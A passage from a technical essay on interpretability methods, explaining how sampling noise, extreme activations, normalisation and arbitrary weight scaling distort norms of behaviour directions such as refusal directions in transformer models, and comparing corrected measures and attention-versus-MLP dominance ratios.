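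Late layers may still be important. Sun and colleagues removed one layer at a time from several open models and found that removing a deep layer often barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Csordás and colleagues also skipped one layer at a time, but measured the change in the model's output probabilities on maths problems. By that measure, the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones, even though they had little influence on other layers' computations. The two results are compatible because a layer can change the probabilities without changing which answer is most likely. In refusal studies, a late layer's write could still determine whether the first word of the answer is a refusal, even if the write is small relative to the residual stream.

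Researchers also disagree about whether growth in variance causes late layers to contribute less. Sun and colleagues proposed dividing each layer's normalised input by the square root of the layer's number, and reported lower training loss in models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tried the same change and found no discernible improvement in how much the models used their later layers. The growth is well documented, but a layer's relative norm is weak evidence of how useful the layer is.

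Another problem with comparing residual directions at successive layers is that each layer inherits most of its stream from earlier layers. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, compared the streams at every pair of layers in 16 models and condensed the similarities into one number, which ranges from 1 if the streams are all alike to the number of layers if they are all unrelated. Because the stream accumulates, this number would stay below 2 even if every layer wrote something unrelated to all the others. Fifteen of the 16 models fell below that reference value. A long refusal direction at each of twenty consecutive layers may therefore be one difference that an early layer wrote and the stream carried forward, and should not count as twenty separate findings.

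### Noise in a mean difference

A mean difference calculated from a finite number of prompts contains sampling error, and in a space with thousands of dimensions the error can be longer than the true difference. The reasoning is elementary statistics. Let $r$ be the true difference between the two averages, and $\hat r$ the estimate from $n$ independent prompts of each kind. The estimate is the true difference plus an error that averages zero, so the cross term vanishes and

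$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat r\rVert^2 = \lVert r\rVert^2 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_H)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_B)}{n}$$

Here $\Sigma_H$ and $\Sigma_B$ are the covariance matrices of the activations on prompts with and without the behaviour. The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, sums the variances of all the coordinates. Each coordinate adds a little error, and the errors can't cancel because they are squared.

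Suppose activations have 4,096 coordinates, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a variance of 1. Suppose also that there are 128 prompts of each kind, the number that Arditi and colleagues used, and that the two kinds don't differ at all. Each noise term is then 4,096/128 = 32, so the expected squared norm is 64 and the measured direction has a length of about 8. At a site where the coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.2, the variances are 25 times smaller and the length is about 1.6.

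If the first site is the residual stream and the second is an attention output, the measured residual direction is five times as long as the attention direction, even though neither site carries information about the behaviour. A real signal shrinks the gap, but noise still matters unless the signal is strong. The table shows the measured lengths when both sites have the same true difference.

| True length at both sites | Measured, standard deviation 1 | Measured, standard deviation 0.2 | Ratio |
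|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 1.1 |

Repeating the measurement on fresh prompts wouldn't reveal that a length comes entirely from noise. If the 4,096 coordinates vary independently and follow a normal distribution, such a length falls between about 7.8 and 8.2 in roughly 19 out of 20 repetitions, because the many small squared errors add up to nearly the same total each time. The vector's direction would change with every repetition, but a table of norms doesn't show direction. Coordinates in real models are correlated, so the length varies more between repetitions, though the formula for the expected squared length still holds.

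The length due to noise also depends on the number of prompts. In the same illustration, noise alone would give a length of 16 with 32 prompts of each kind and about 2.8 with 1,024. Halving the noise takes four times as many prompts, so raw norms from studies with different sample sizes aren't directly comparable. Noise can also increase with depth. If the variation between prompts grows at the same rate as the residual stream, so does the length of a direction made entirely of noise, and a plot of its norm across layers could be mistaken for evidence of a behaviour that builds up through the network.

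Error also biases projection shares. Each write's error is part of the total's error, so the two are correlated, which biases their dot product. If there were no true difference and the writes varied independently, each write's share would be close to its fraction of the total variance. The shares would still sum to one, and the sublayer with the noisiest output would appear to have produced most of the direction, even though the direction was only noise.

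A direction that reliably changes a model's behaviour on separate prompts, as Arditi and colleagues' directions did, can't be pure noise. But its measured length still includes some noise, and the amount differs between kinds of activation.

### A few very large values

A norm squares every coordinate, so one extreme value can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. If 4,095 coordinates have a size of 0.1 and the last has a size of 50, the norm is 50.4. Without the last coordinate, it would be 6.4. Researchers call such extreme values massive activations and cite them as one reason to distrust norms. Ferrando and colleagues adopted a distance based on absolute values instead of squares partly for this reason.

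Subtracting one mean from the other cancels a large coordinate only if that coordinate has the same average on both sets of prompts. Suppose the extreme coordinate averages 50 on harmless prompts and 52 on harmful ones, while each of the other 4,095 coordinates differs by 0.02. The extreme coordinate then supplies about 71% of the squared length of the difference, even though it changed by only 4%. That change might be related to refusal, or it might come from punctuation or prompt length.

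Real models have coordinates of this kind, and Kobayashi and colleagues measured their effect in a study of MLPs. They scored how much each MLP changes the ranking of input tokens by influence, where 0 means no change. When they left out the 1% of coordinates that the next normalisation step shrinks most, the average score fell from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2 and from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT-base. Vectors in these models have 768 coordinates, so about eight coordinates accounted for most of the MLPs' apparent effect on the ranking.

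The MLP outputs were largest in the coordinates that the next normalisation step shrank. In the layers where MLPs had a relatively large effect, the correlation between a coordinate's average size and its learned scaling factor ranged from −0.45 to −0.78 in BERT models, and from −0.22 to −0.59 in GPT-2. A norm calculated before the scaling can therefore depend mostly on coordinates that barely reach the next sublayer. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that these coordinates may act as flags for possible changes, which normalisation then suppresses. However, they measured influence between tokens in small models, and the coordinates may play a different role in a refusal direction in a larger model.

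Extreme values can also be concentrated in one token. Gahtan and colleagues found that the norm at the first position of a text spikes to 310 times the ordinary level at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, and to 11 times at layer 7 of Gemma 3 12B. They measured similarity between layers using averages over whole passages, so these spikes affected the results. With the default version of the measure, Gemma 3 12B was the only one of the 16 models above the reference value. Rescaling every token to the same length before averaging brought it below that value.

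The first token's spike can affect a direction calculated from averages over all tokens, whereas a direction read at a single template token isn't exposed in this way. In Llama 3.1 8B the first token is a fixed marker that can't attend to anything before it, so its activation is the same on every prompt. It cancels in a mean difference only if it has the same weight in both averages. Suppose the harmful prompts have 10 tokens, the harmless ones have 20, and the first token's activation has length 310 while ordinary activations have length 1. The first token adds 310/10 = 31 units to the harmful average and 310/20 = 15.5 units to the harmless one. The resulting "behavioural direction" has a component of 15.5 units that reflects only prompt length.

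### Arbitrary units inside a sublayer

The problems so far affect vectors measured in the residual stream or at a sublayer's output. Inside a sublayer there is a more basic one, because the scale of the vectors is partly arbitrary. In the formula for an attention head, the value matrix and the output matrix appear only as a product. Multiply the value matrix and its bias by a number $c$, and divide the output matrix by $c$:

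$$\big(x\,(cW^V) + c\,b^V\big)\,\big(\tfrac{1}{c}W^O\big) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

The head still writes the same vector, so the model's predictions don't change. But every vector measured between the two matrices is now $c$ times as long. With $c = 10$, a mean-difference direction from inside the head would have ten times its former norm. If only one head were rescaled, it would move up any ranking of heads by this norm.

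Angles inside a head are arbitrary as well. Multiplying the value matrix by any invertible matrix $M$ and the output matrix by its inverse leaves the head's output unchanged, but can change angles by stretching some directions inside the head and shrinking others. When several heads share a value matrix, as in grouped-query attention, $M$ can still be any invertible matrix, but the same $M$ has to apply to all of them, with its inverse in each head's slice of the output matrix.

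Most recent open models use a gated MLP, which has three matrices. With $\tilde{x}$ for the normalised input, its write is

$$m = \big(g(\tilde{x}\,W_{\text{gate}}) \odot \tilde{x}\,W_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}$$

where $g$ is a non-linear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The up-projection $W_{\text{up}}$ doesn't pass through the non-linear function, so multiplying it by $c$ multiplies every hidden value by $c$. Dividing the down-projection $W_{\text{down}}$ by $c$ restores the original write.

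The rescaling can differ from one hidden unit to the next. Suppose a unit has a gate value of 0.5, an up-projection value of 3 and an output vector of (2, 0). Its hidden value is 1.5, so it contributes (3, 0) to the write. If we multiply its up-projection weights by 10 and divide its output vector by 10, the hidden value becomes 15 and the output vector becomes (0.2, 0), but the contribution is still (3, 0). Rescaling can therefore arbitrarily change a ranking of hidden units by activation size without changing the model's output. The same exchange doesn't generally work with the gate matrix, because functions such as SiLU, the usual choice for $g$, don't scale in proportion to their input.

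Sublayer inputs can also be rescaled without changing the sublayer's output, because the normalisation step multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Doubling that factor and halving the weights that multiply the coordinate leaves the output the same. The norms of directions extracted at sublayer inputs, as in part of *Steering at the Source*, therefore depend on how training happened to divide the scale between the factors and the weights.

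Weight decay limits how extreme these scales become during training. It penalises large weights, and for a simple product of two matrices the penalty is lowest when both have the same norm, so a trained model is unlikely to have a value matrix thousands of times larger than its output matrix. But weight decay acts on the size of the weights, which gives no reason to expect longer internal vectors in the heads that matter more for refusal.

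These exchanges leave every write unchanged, so the norms of attention and MLP outputs are in the same units within one model. The units can still differ between models. In a standard pre-norm model, multiplying the embedding and every write by the same number would scale the whole stream by that number, but the normalisation steps would remove the change almost exactly before it reached any sublayer. Every raw norm in the stream would change, while projection shares would stay the same. Such a difference in scale may partly explain why Joad and colleagues needed such different steering strengths for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B.

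## How can contributions be put on a common scale?

Projection shares can be used to compare the writes that add up to one residual direction, but not directions from different layers or models, or vectors measured inside a sublayer. For those, researchers convert the raw norm into other units. The right units depend on whether they are measuring how large a difference is, how well it separates prompts, how much of it reaches the next sublayer, or how much it changes the output.

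### Relative to the typical activation

The simplest correction divides the direction's norm by the average norm of the activations at the same site:

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x\rVert}$$

This ratio stays the same if every activation at the site is multiplied by a constant, so using it removes differences in units between models. Steering studies use the same idea to set strengths. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and divided the length of each added vector by the mean length of the unsteered stream at that layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the length of each token's own activation instead, so a strength of 0.5 always adds a vector half as long as that activation.

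Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found that raw units can be misleading. The ratio ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 across the Qwen3 models they tested, with no clear relation to model size, so the same raw strength was a different intervention in each model. Larger models seemed easier to steer when the comparison used raw strengths, a fixed layer and a simple measure of the effect. This trend was no longer significant once they corrected the strengths and chose the layer and strength on held-out concepts, although their data could not rule out a moderate trend. Correcting only the measure of the effect also removed the trend, so raw units were not its only cause.

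The average norm depends heavily on which tokens it covers. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured how much norms vary three quarters of the way through seven models. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the standard deviation was 8% of the mean across last prompt tokens but 140% across all prompt tokens, largely because the first tokens have unusual norms. In Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation was 53% of the mean even across last prompt tokens, so no single value is typical. The average should at least come from the token position where the researcher measured the direction.

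The ratio is also a poor way to compare attention outputs with the residual stream. Suppose an attention output has a typical length of 2 and a direction of length 1, while the stream has a typical length of 100 and a direction of length 10. The attention output has the higher ratio, 0.5 compared with 0.1, but it supplies at most a tenth of the residual direction. Its high ratio means only that much of what the attention block writes differs between the two sets of prompts.

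A direction's norm can be small relative to the residual stream's and still reflect a large difference between prompts, because much of an activation's length may be the same on every prompt. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of fear-related directions in a vision-language model, the directions' norms were 33 to 59, while the stream's mean norms were about 244 to 391. Adding a vector as long as the stream would have moved activations about seven times as far as the average difference between threatening and neutral scenes. The study therefore used the direction's own length as its unit of steering strength.

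### Relative to the spread between prompts

To find out how well a direction separates two sets of prompts, one can compare the gap between the averages with the spread inside each set. For a direction $w$,

$$d' = \frac{w\cdot(\mu_H-\mu_B)}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_H^2+\sigma_B^2)}}$$

where $\mu_H$ and $\mu_B$ are the average activations, and $\sigma_H^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the projections onto $w$. This measure, called d-prime, stays the same if we rescale the activations or add a constant vector to all of them. If both sets of projections follow normal distributions with equal spread, the best threshold classifies a fraction $\Phi(d'/2)$ of prompts correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives an accuracy of 69% for a d-prime of 1, 84% for 2 and 93% for 3.

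The prompts used to find a direction can't be used to judge how well it separates the two classes of prompts. In the previous section's example of pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the measured direction had a length of about 8. Along that direction, the same prompts have a d-prime of about 8, which implies almost perfect accuracy. On new prompts, the accuracy would be 50%. Wu and colleagues saw a similar drop in real data when they looked for single neurons that respond to a concept. On one representative model, d-prime was about 6 on the data used to select the neurons and about 2 on held-out data.

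Even an accurate held-out value doesn't measure how much a write contributes. A write that differs by 0.01 between the two sets, with a standard deviation of 0.002, has a d-prime of 5, but it may be far too small to affect later layers. Probe accuracy also levels off near 100%, where it can't distinguish between strong signals.

The covariance-weighted norm, or Mahalanobis norm, applies the same correction to all directions at once:

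$$D = \sqrt{r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each set, averaged over the two sets. $D$ is the largest d-prime any direction can achieve, and $\Sigma^{-1}r$ is the direction that achieves it. In an invented example, the two sets' means differ by 4 in the first coordinate, which has a standard deviation of 8, and by 1 in the second, which has a standard deviation of 0.5. The coordinates vary independently. The raw norm is 4.1 and comes mostly from the first coordinate. Projecting onto the mean difference gives a d-prime of 0.53, but $D$ is 2.06 because the second coordinate's difference is much larger relative to its standard deviation.

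$D$ stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, so it does not depend on the arbitrary scales and angles inside an attention head. However, $\Sigma$ is hard to estimate. With 256 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, the estimated matrix has no inverse, and the usual remedy of adding a small constant to its diagonal makes $D$ depend on the coordinates again. Estimating $\Sigma$ is more practical inside a head, where vectors have far fewer coordinates. $D$ also gives great weight to small, consistent differences, whether or not the model uses them.

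### After the next normalisation

Another option is to measure how much a write changes the normalised copy of the stream that the next sublayer reads. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, root mean square $\rho$ and learned gains $g$, RMSNorm gives

$$N(x) = g\odot\frac{x}{\rho(x)}, \qquad \rho(x) = \frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt d}$$

This leaves out the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Now add a small vector $\delta$ to $x$. The squared length becomes $\lVert x\rVert^2 + 2\,x\cdot\delta + \lVert\delta\rVert^2$, and the last term is negligible when $\delta$ is small. Taking the square root gives

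$$\rho(x+\delta) \approx \rho(x)\left(1+\frac{x\cdot\delta}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right)$$

Dividing $x+\delta$ by this, again ignoring products of small terms, and subtracting the original output leaves

$$N(x+\delta)-N(x) \approx \frac{g}{\rho(x)}\odot\left(\delta-\frac{x\cdot\delta}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\,x\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the part of $\delta$ perpendicular to $x$. The part along $x$ only changes the length, and the division removes that change. *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (2026) proves the result for RMSNorm without the gains and calls RMSNorm a "radial filter". LayerNorm does the same and also removes any change that is equal in every coordinate, as *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) points out.

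For example, an early sublayer and a much later one might both read a write of length 2 in a stream with 4,096 coordinates. At the early sublayer, the stream has length 32, so $\rho = 32/64 = 0.5$, and the write is at 60 degrees to it. By the later sublayer, other layers have added unrelated content, so the stream has length 256 and the write is almost perpendicular to it.

| | Early sublayer | Late sublayer |
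|---|---|---|
| Length of the write | 2 | 2 |
| Part perpendicular to the stream | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| Root mean square of the stream | 0.5 | 4 |
| Change in the normalised copy, all gains 1 | 3.46 | 0.50 |

The same write changes the early sublayer's input about seven times as much. But if the gains were 0.2 at the early sublayer and 1.4 at the late one, both changes would be about 0.7. Larger weights in the late sublayer could also make up the difference, but this measure doesn't include them. Scaling the whole stream doesn't affect the measure, but moving scale between the gains and the next weight matrix does. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) shows how to fold the gains into that matrix. One can then measure the change in the matrix's output, such as an attention head's queries.

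### Freezing the normalisation scale

The derivation treats a write as a small change. To split the whole normalised vector among its parts, researchers instead record $\rho$ on each prompt and hold it fixed. If the stream is the sum of parts $x_c$, then

$$N(x) = \sum_c g\odot\frac{x_c}{\rho(x)}$$

This split is exact for the recorded run. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the method as widely used for attributing a model's output scores to its components.

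Freezing the scale treats it as fixed when one part is removed or changed, which is generally false. Suppose a write of length 2 points in the same direction as the stream, which has length 20 with the write included. The frozen split assigns the write a tenth of the normalised vector. But removing the write only shortens the stream to 18, so the normalised vector doesn't change. The frozen split therefore describes how the recorded vector was made up, not what would change without the write. The part of the write perpendicular to the stream, which is zero here, estimates that change.

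Removing a write that points in another direction usually shortens the stream, so the remaining parts grow after normalisation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this effect in GPT-2 small, where some backup heads contribute more after researchers remove the main heads. With the normalisation scales fixed at their original values, the known backup heads still showed 81% of that growth, so rescaling explained only a minor part of the compensation in this case.

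The frozen value should come from the same prompt and token as the contribution it scales. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) notes that the scale varies little between prompts, except at the first token and at end-of-text markers. But replacing it with an average in every layer at once broke GPT-2 beyond repair. An average can also hide a real difference between prompts. If a block writes the same vector of length 6 on every prompt, but $\rho$ is 2 on harmful prompts and 3 on harmless ones, the next sublayer receives a vector of length 3 on harmful prompts and 2 on harmless ones.

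### Weighted by the effect on the output

A gradient-weighted contribution goes further and estimates how much a write difference would change the model's output. Choose an output measure $F$, such as the score for a word that begins a refusal minus the score for a word that begins an answer. The contribution of part $c$ is

$$q_c = r_c\cdot\nabla F$$

where the gradient $\nabla F$ shows how quickly $F$ responds to a small change in each coordinate. The result is in the units of $F$, so one can compare attention with MLPs and early layers with late ones. It also works inside a sublayer, because multiplying the internal vectors by 10 divides their gradients by 10.

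The gradient accounts for every later weight matrix and normalisation step. *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (2026) shows that backpropagating through RMSNorm removes the gradient's component along the activation and then divides by the scale, which is the correction derived above. Researchers can also freeze the scale when computing the gradient. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) does so because ordinary gradients include the growth of the other parts when a component is removed, which makes that component look less important than its direct contribution.

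If every part uses the gradient at the same point in the stream, the contributions add up to $r\cdot\nabla F$. If each write uses the gradient at the point where it enters the stream, an early write's score includes its influence on later sublayers, so adding it to those sublayers' own scores counts that influence twice.

A gradient describes the effect of small changes and can be badly wrong for large ones. Suppose a write supplies all 7 units of the log-odds in favour of refusal, giving a refusal probability of 99.9%. The gradient of the probability is almost zero this close to the maximum, so the formula predicts that removing the write would lower the probability by only 0.6 percentage points, when the actual drop would be about 50. Using the log-odds as $F$ avoids this particular error, but attention and MLP blocks contain other non-linear functions that can cause similar ones.

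Activation size and gradient-weighted size can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English, removed the top-ranked ones and checked whether predictions in that language worsened more. When they ranked neurons by gradient times activation, the effect was significant for Chinese in all 17 models but for English in only five. When they ranked them by the difference in activation size, it was significant for each language in seven of the nine models tested.

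### Separating signal from noise

A measure still has sampling error after it is divided by a better unit. A shuffled-label test shows how large the measure can get by chance. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels "harmful" and "harmless", recomputes the direction and the measure, and repeats this $m$ times. If $k$ of the $m$ shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(k+1)/(m+1)$. If the researcher picked the best of 32 layers, each shuffle must include the same choice, because the best of 32 random results can be large by chance.

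Raj applied such controls to steering, using 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength. Steering along the real directions moved the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average. Steering with shuffled labels or with random vectors of the same length had effects near zero. Random vectors also had effects near zero when their strengths were tuned to disturb predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction did, so neither length nor general disruption explains the effect. Each comparison used only 20 random directions, too few for a precise p-value, so Raj treats the individual comparisons as descriptive.

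A split-half estimate recovers the length of the true difference. Divide the prompts of each kind into two halves and compute a direction from each. The errors in the two directions are independent, so the expected value of $\hat r^{(1)}\cdot\hat r^{(2)}$ is $\lVert r\rVert^2$. In the earlier example with a true length of 4, each half-sample direction would have a length of about 12, and their cosine similarity would be only 0.11. But their dot product would be about 16, which gives the correct length. The same method corrects projection shares:

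$$\hat s_c = \frac{\hat r_c^{(1)}\cdot\hat r^{(2)}}{\hat r^{(1)}\cdot\hat r^{(2)}}$$

These shares still sum to one, and noise in a write no longer inflates its share. They are unstable when the denominator is close to zero, so it helps to average the numerator and denominator over many random splits before dividing.

One can also subtract the expected noise from the squared norm:

$$\lVert\hat r\rVert^2 - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(S_H)}{n_H} - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(S_B)}{n_B}$$

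$S_H$ and $S_B$ are the sample covariance matrices, and $n_H$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of prompts. A measured length of 8.9 has a square of about 80, and subtracting the noise of 64 leaves 16, which again gives a length of 4. Both methods assume independent prompts. If a dataset contains many rewordings of the same request, the subtraction removes too little noise, and all rewordings of a request should go in the same half of a split.

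Confidence intervals usually come from the bootstrap, which draws prompts at random with replacement, recomputes the measure and repeats this thousands of times. The bootstrap can fail badly for a norm, because resampling adds the noise a second time. In the same example, the resampled directions would typically have length 12, although the measured length is 8.9 and the true length is 4. It is safer to fix the direction using one set of prompts, then bootstrap the projection onto it using another set. An interval for attention's share minus the MLPs' share should use the same resampled prompts for both, since their errors are correlated.

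### Whether direction or magnitude carries the information

These corrections treat an activation's length partly as a nuisance, so it matters whether models use length themselves. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) compared stretching or shrinking each activation with turning it towards a random perpendicular direction without changing its length. Both changes moved the activation the same distance. They made these changes at every token in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model whose activations in those layers typically have lengths of 15 to 25.

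| Distance moved | Increase in loss, length changed | Increase in loss, direction changed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 |

Changing the direction increased the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, by up to 42.9 times as much as changing the length. This ratio fell as both changes approached complete disruption. Changing the length did more damage when the model had to prefer sentences with correct subject-verb agreement. At a distance of 5, it reduced accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while changing the direction reduced it only to 87.9%.

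Aparin and Gaintseva studied truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They trained linear probes on the original activations, on activations rescaled to length one, and on the lengths alone. Probes on the original and rescaled activations were about equally accurate, while probes on length alone stayed near chance. They then steered activations to a fixed angle with a concept direction and varied only the length. At the strongest setting, making activations 20% longer improved perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text, by a factor of about 1.8, but changed performance on the concept tasks by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

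Low probe accuracy doesn't mean that a model can do without length. In Pythia, too, length alone was a weak guide to a word's part of speech, with an accuracy of 29.7% against 16.7% by chance, yet changing length damaged agreement more than changing direction did. The steering results suggest that changing length isn't always harmful, since a longer activation helped the model tolerate a large change in direction.

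Length may matter because the same later write changes the direction of a longer residual stream vector less. Neither study tested this explanation. Aparin and Gaintseva propose instead that a longer activation can hold more information besides the steered concept.

The Pythia result may not carry over to current models. Vardhan and Teja found a similar effect on loss in OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, but in TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, changing length was about five times as damaging as changing direction. They suggest that the type of normalisation may explain this. But they matched distances in raw units, and the same distance can be a very different fraction of the stream's length in another model. The two kinds of change also stopped being equal in size after the first affected layer. In Pythia-410M, a change in direction with a distance of 5 moved the final activations by 123.8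 units, while a change in length with the same distance moved them by 38.9.

Both experiments changed whole activations, so they don't show whether the norm of a mean-difference direction is meaningful. Whether it is depends on which of the following questions the researcher is asking.

| Measure | Question answered | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Direction norm divided by typical activation norm | How large is the difference compared with ordinary activations at this site? | How much a sublayer contributed to the residual direction |
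| Separation in standard deviations (d-prime), or probe accuracy | How reliably does this direction distinguish the two sets of prompts? | Whether the difference is large enough to matter, or whether the model uses it |
| Mahalanobis norm | How well could the best linear direction distinguish them? | Whether the model uses that direction; it is also unreliable with too few prompts |
| Change after the next normalisation | How much does the write change what a particular sublayer reads? | How strongly that sublayer responds |
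| Gradient-weighted contribution | How much would a small change along the write difference affect a chosen output? | The effect of a large change, such as removing the write, or the effect on other outputs |

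## What does it show when attention or the MLPs dominate?

Researchers often compare attention and MLPs with a single number, the size of one's contribution divided by the size of the other's. If this ratio is well above one, they say that the first dominates. The dominance ratio has no standard definition, and there are at least four ways to calculate it.

An invented six-layer model shows how much they can differ. The MLPs write (1, 3) and (1, −3) in alternate layers. Attention writes (4, 0) in the last layer and nothing before that. The direction is the sum of all the writes, (10, 0).

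| Ratio | Calculation | Apparent leader |
|---|---|---|
| Residual norm to last attention norm | 10 / 4 = 2.5 | Residual stream |
| Summed MLP norms to summed attention norms | 19.0 / 4 = 4.7 | MLPs |
| Summed MLP projections to summed attention projections | 6 / 4 = 1.5 | MLPs |
| Largest attention projection to largest MLP projection | 4 / 1 = 4 | Attention |

The summed norms exaggerate the MLPs' lead because the MLP writes cancel each other along the second axis. The summed projections add up the projection shares for each kind of component, here 0.6 and 0.4. Only they divide up the direction itself. The largest single projection measures how concentrated a contribution is, and it depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. If four heads each supplied one of attention's 4 units, counting heads as separate components would reduce the last ratio from 4 to 1.

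*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) computes projections inside each component, before the output matrix $W$, to avoid noise from that matrix. It maps the target direction $r$ into the component's internal space and compares it with the internal activation $o$ there. For a plain dot product, this gives the same result as projecting after the output matrix, because $(oW)\cdot r = o\cdot(rW^\top)$. The scores add up to the total projection, so they should match the projection shares before division by $\lVert r\rVert^2$.

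### The baseline for a residual ratio

The ratio of the running total's length to the length of a single write depends on the directions of the writes. If $N$ writes have the same length and are all at right angles to each other, the ratio is $\sqrt N$, as with the random layer outputs considered earlier. A 32-layer model makes 64 writes, so its ratio would be 8. If all 64 pointed the same way, the ratio would be 64. If half pointed one way and half the opposite way, the total would be zero, and writes that nearly cancel can give a ratio below 1.

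Between these extremes, the ratio for writes of equal length depends on $\bar c$, the average cosine similarity between pairs of writes:

$$R = \sqrt{N\,\big(1+(N-1)\,\bar c\big)}$$

With 64 writes, an average cosine of 0.05 doubles the ratio to 16.3, and an average of −0.01 lowers it to 4.9. A measured ratio of 20 would imply an average cosine of about 0.08. The ratio therefore measures how closely the writes align in direction. It would stay the same if we relabelled every attention write as an MLP write.

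The baseline also rises with depth. Under the same assumptions, it is 7.2 after 26 layers and 12.6 after 80, so a deeper model can have a higher ratio without building its direction differently. Growth in the writes lowers the baseline. If writes grow by 4.5% per layer, the rate reported for GPT-2 XL, the total after 32 layers is about 4.7 times as long as the last write.

Sampling noise can produce a similar ratio. Independent errors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so 64 equally noisy writes would give a ratio of about 8 even without any behavioural signal.

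Some studies of whole activations use the inverse ratio, dividing the length of each layer's update by the length of the stream it is added to. With this measure, *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports that on a relational reasoning task the first few layers and the final ones contribute much more than those in between. If all updates had the same length and were at right angles to each other, then ignoring the embedding, the next update after $\ell$ layers would be $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ times as long as the stream: a half after four layers and an eighth after 64. The stream's growth is therefore enough to explain the large early values, but the rise in the final layers needs another explanation.

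Interventions can have the same built-in asymmetry. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studies why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, often uses a word that the prompt has told it to avoid. Rana ran each prompt with and without the prohibition, then patched activations from the run without it into the run with it, at the position where the answer begins. When the model had obeyed the prohibition, patching the residual stream raised the probability of the forbidden word by up to 0.38. Patching one layer's attention output changed it by no more than 0.10.

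Rana reasonably infers that no single layer's attention output carries the effect. But the two numbers do not show that attention matters less than some other component. The 0.38 came from patching the stream after the last layer. That vector alone determines the next-word prediction, so replacing it copies the other run's prediction.

### Small denominators and opposite signs

The embedding term is zero at a template token, so the attention and MLP shares sum to one. If attention's total share is $s$, the ratio of attention to MLPs is $s/(1-s)$, which rises steeply as $s$ approaches one.

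| Attention share | MLP share | Attention ÷ MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.12 | 7.3 |
| 0.93 | 0.07 | 13.3 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 49 |
| 1.02 | −0.02 | −51 |

An estimate of 0.93 with a margin of error of 0.05 is fairly precise as a share, but the corresponding ratio could be anywhere from 7 to 49. With a slightly larger margin, the ratio could even be negative. The difference between the two shares is much more stable.

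Negative terms are common in practice. Rana also measured how much each write raised or lowered the forbidden word's logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability. The table gives the last-layer results for prompts where the model would have produced the word with a probability of at least 0.8 if the prompt had not forbidden it. The ratios in the last column are calculated here from Rana's figures.

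| Outcome | MLP contribution | Attention contribution | MLP ÷ attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model avoided the word (465 prompts) | +9.66 | −1.18 | −8.2 |
| Model used the word (438 prompts) | +12.43 | −0.78 | −15.9 |

The ratio nearly doubles in size between the two groups, although the MLP contribution is only 29% larger. Much of the change comes from the small attention term in the denominator. The minus sign also doesn't show whether attention or the MLP opposed the word. Subtracting one row from the other is more informative. The MLP raised the word's logit by 2.77 more in the failures, and attention lowered it by 0.40 less, so the MLP accounts for about 87% of the difference at that layer.

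Attention and MLPs can also have opposite effects on measures other than a projection. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) examined effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of activations occupies. At the layer where activations were most compressed, attention raised effective rank by about 5% on average and the MLP lowered it by about 7%. The signs were the same for both models and all three datasets tested. The net change was small, so dividing either effect by it would give a large number with little meaning.

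### A lead of 5.7 to 1 for the MLPs

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) measured a case of MLP dominance. They asked the 26-layer, instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matching questions about real ones. They measured how far the activations at the last token of each prompt extended along a "detection direction".

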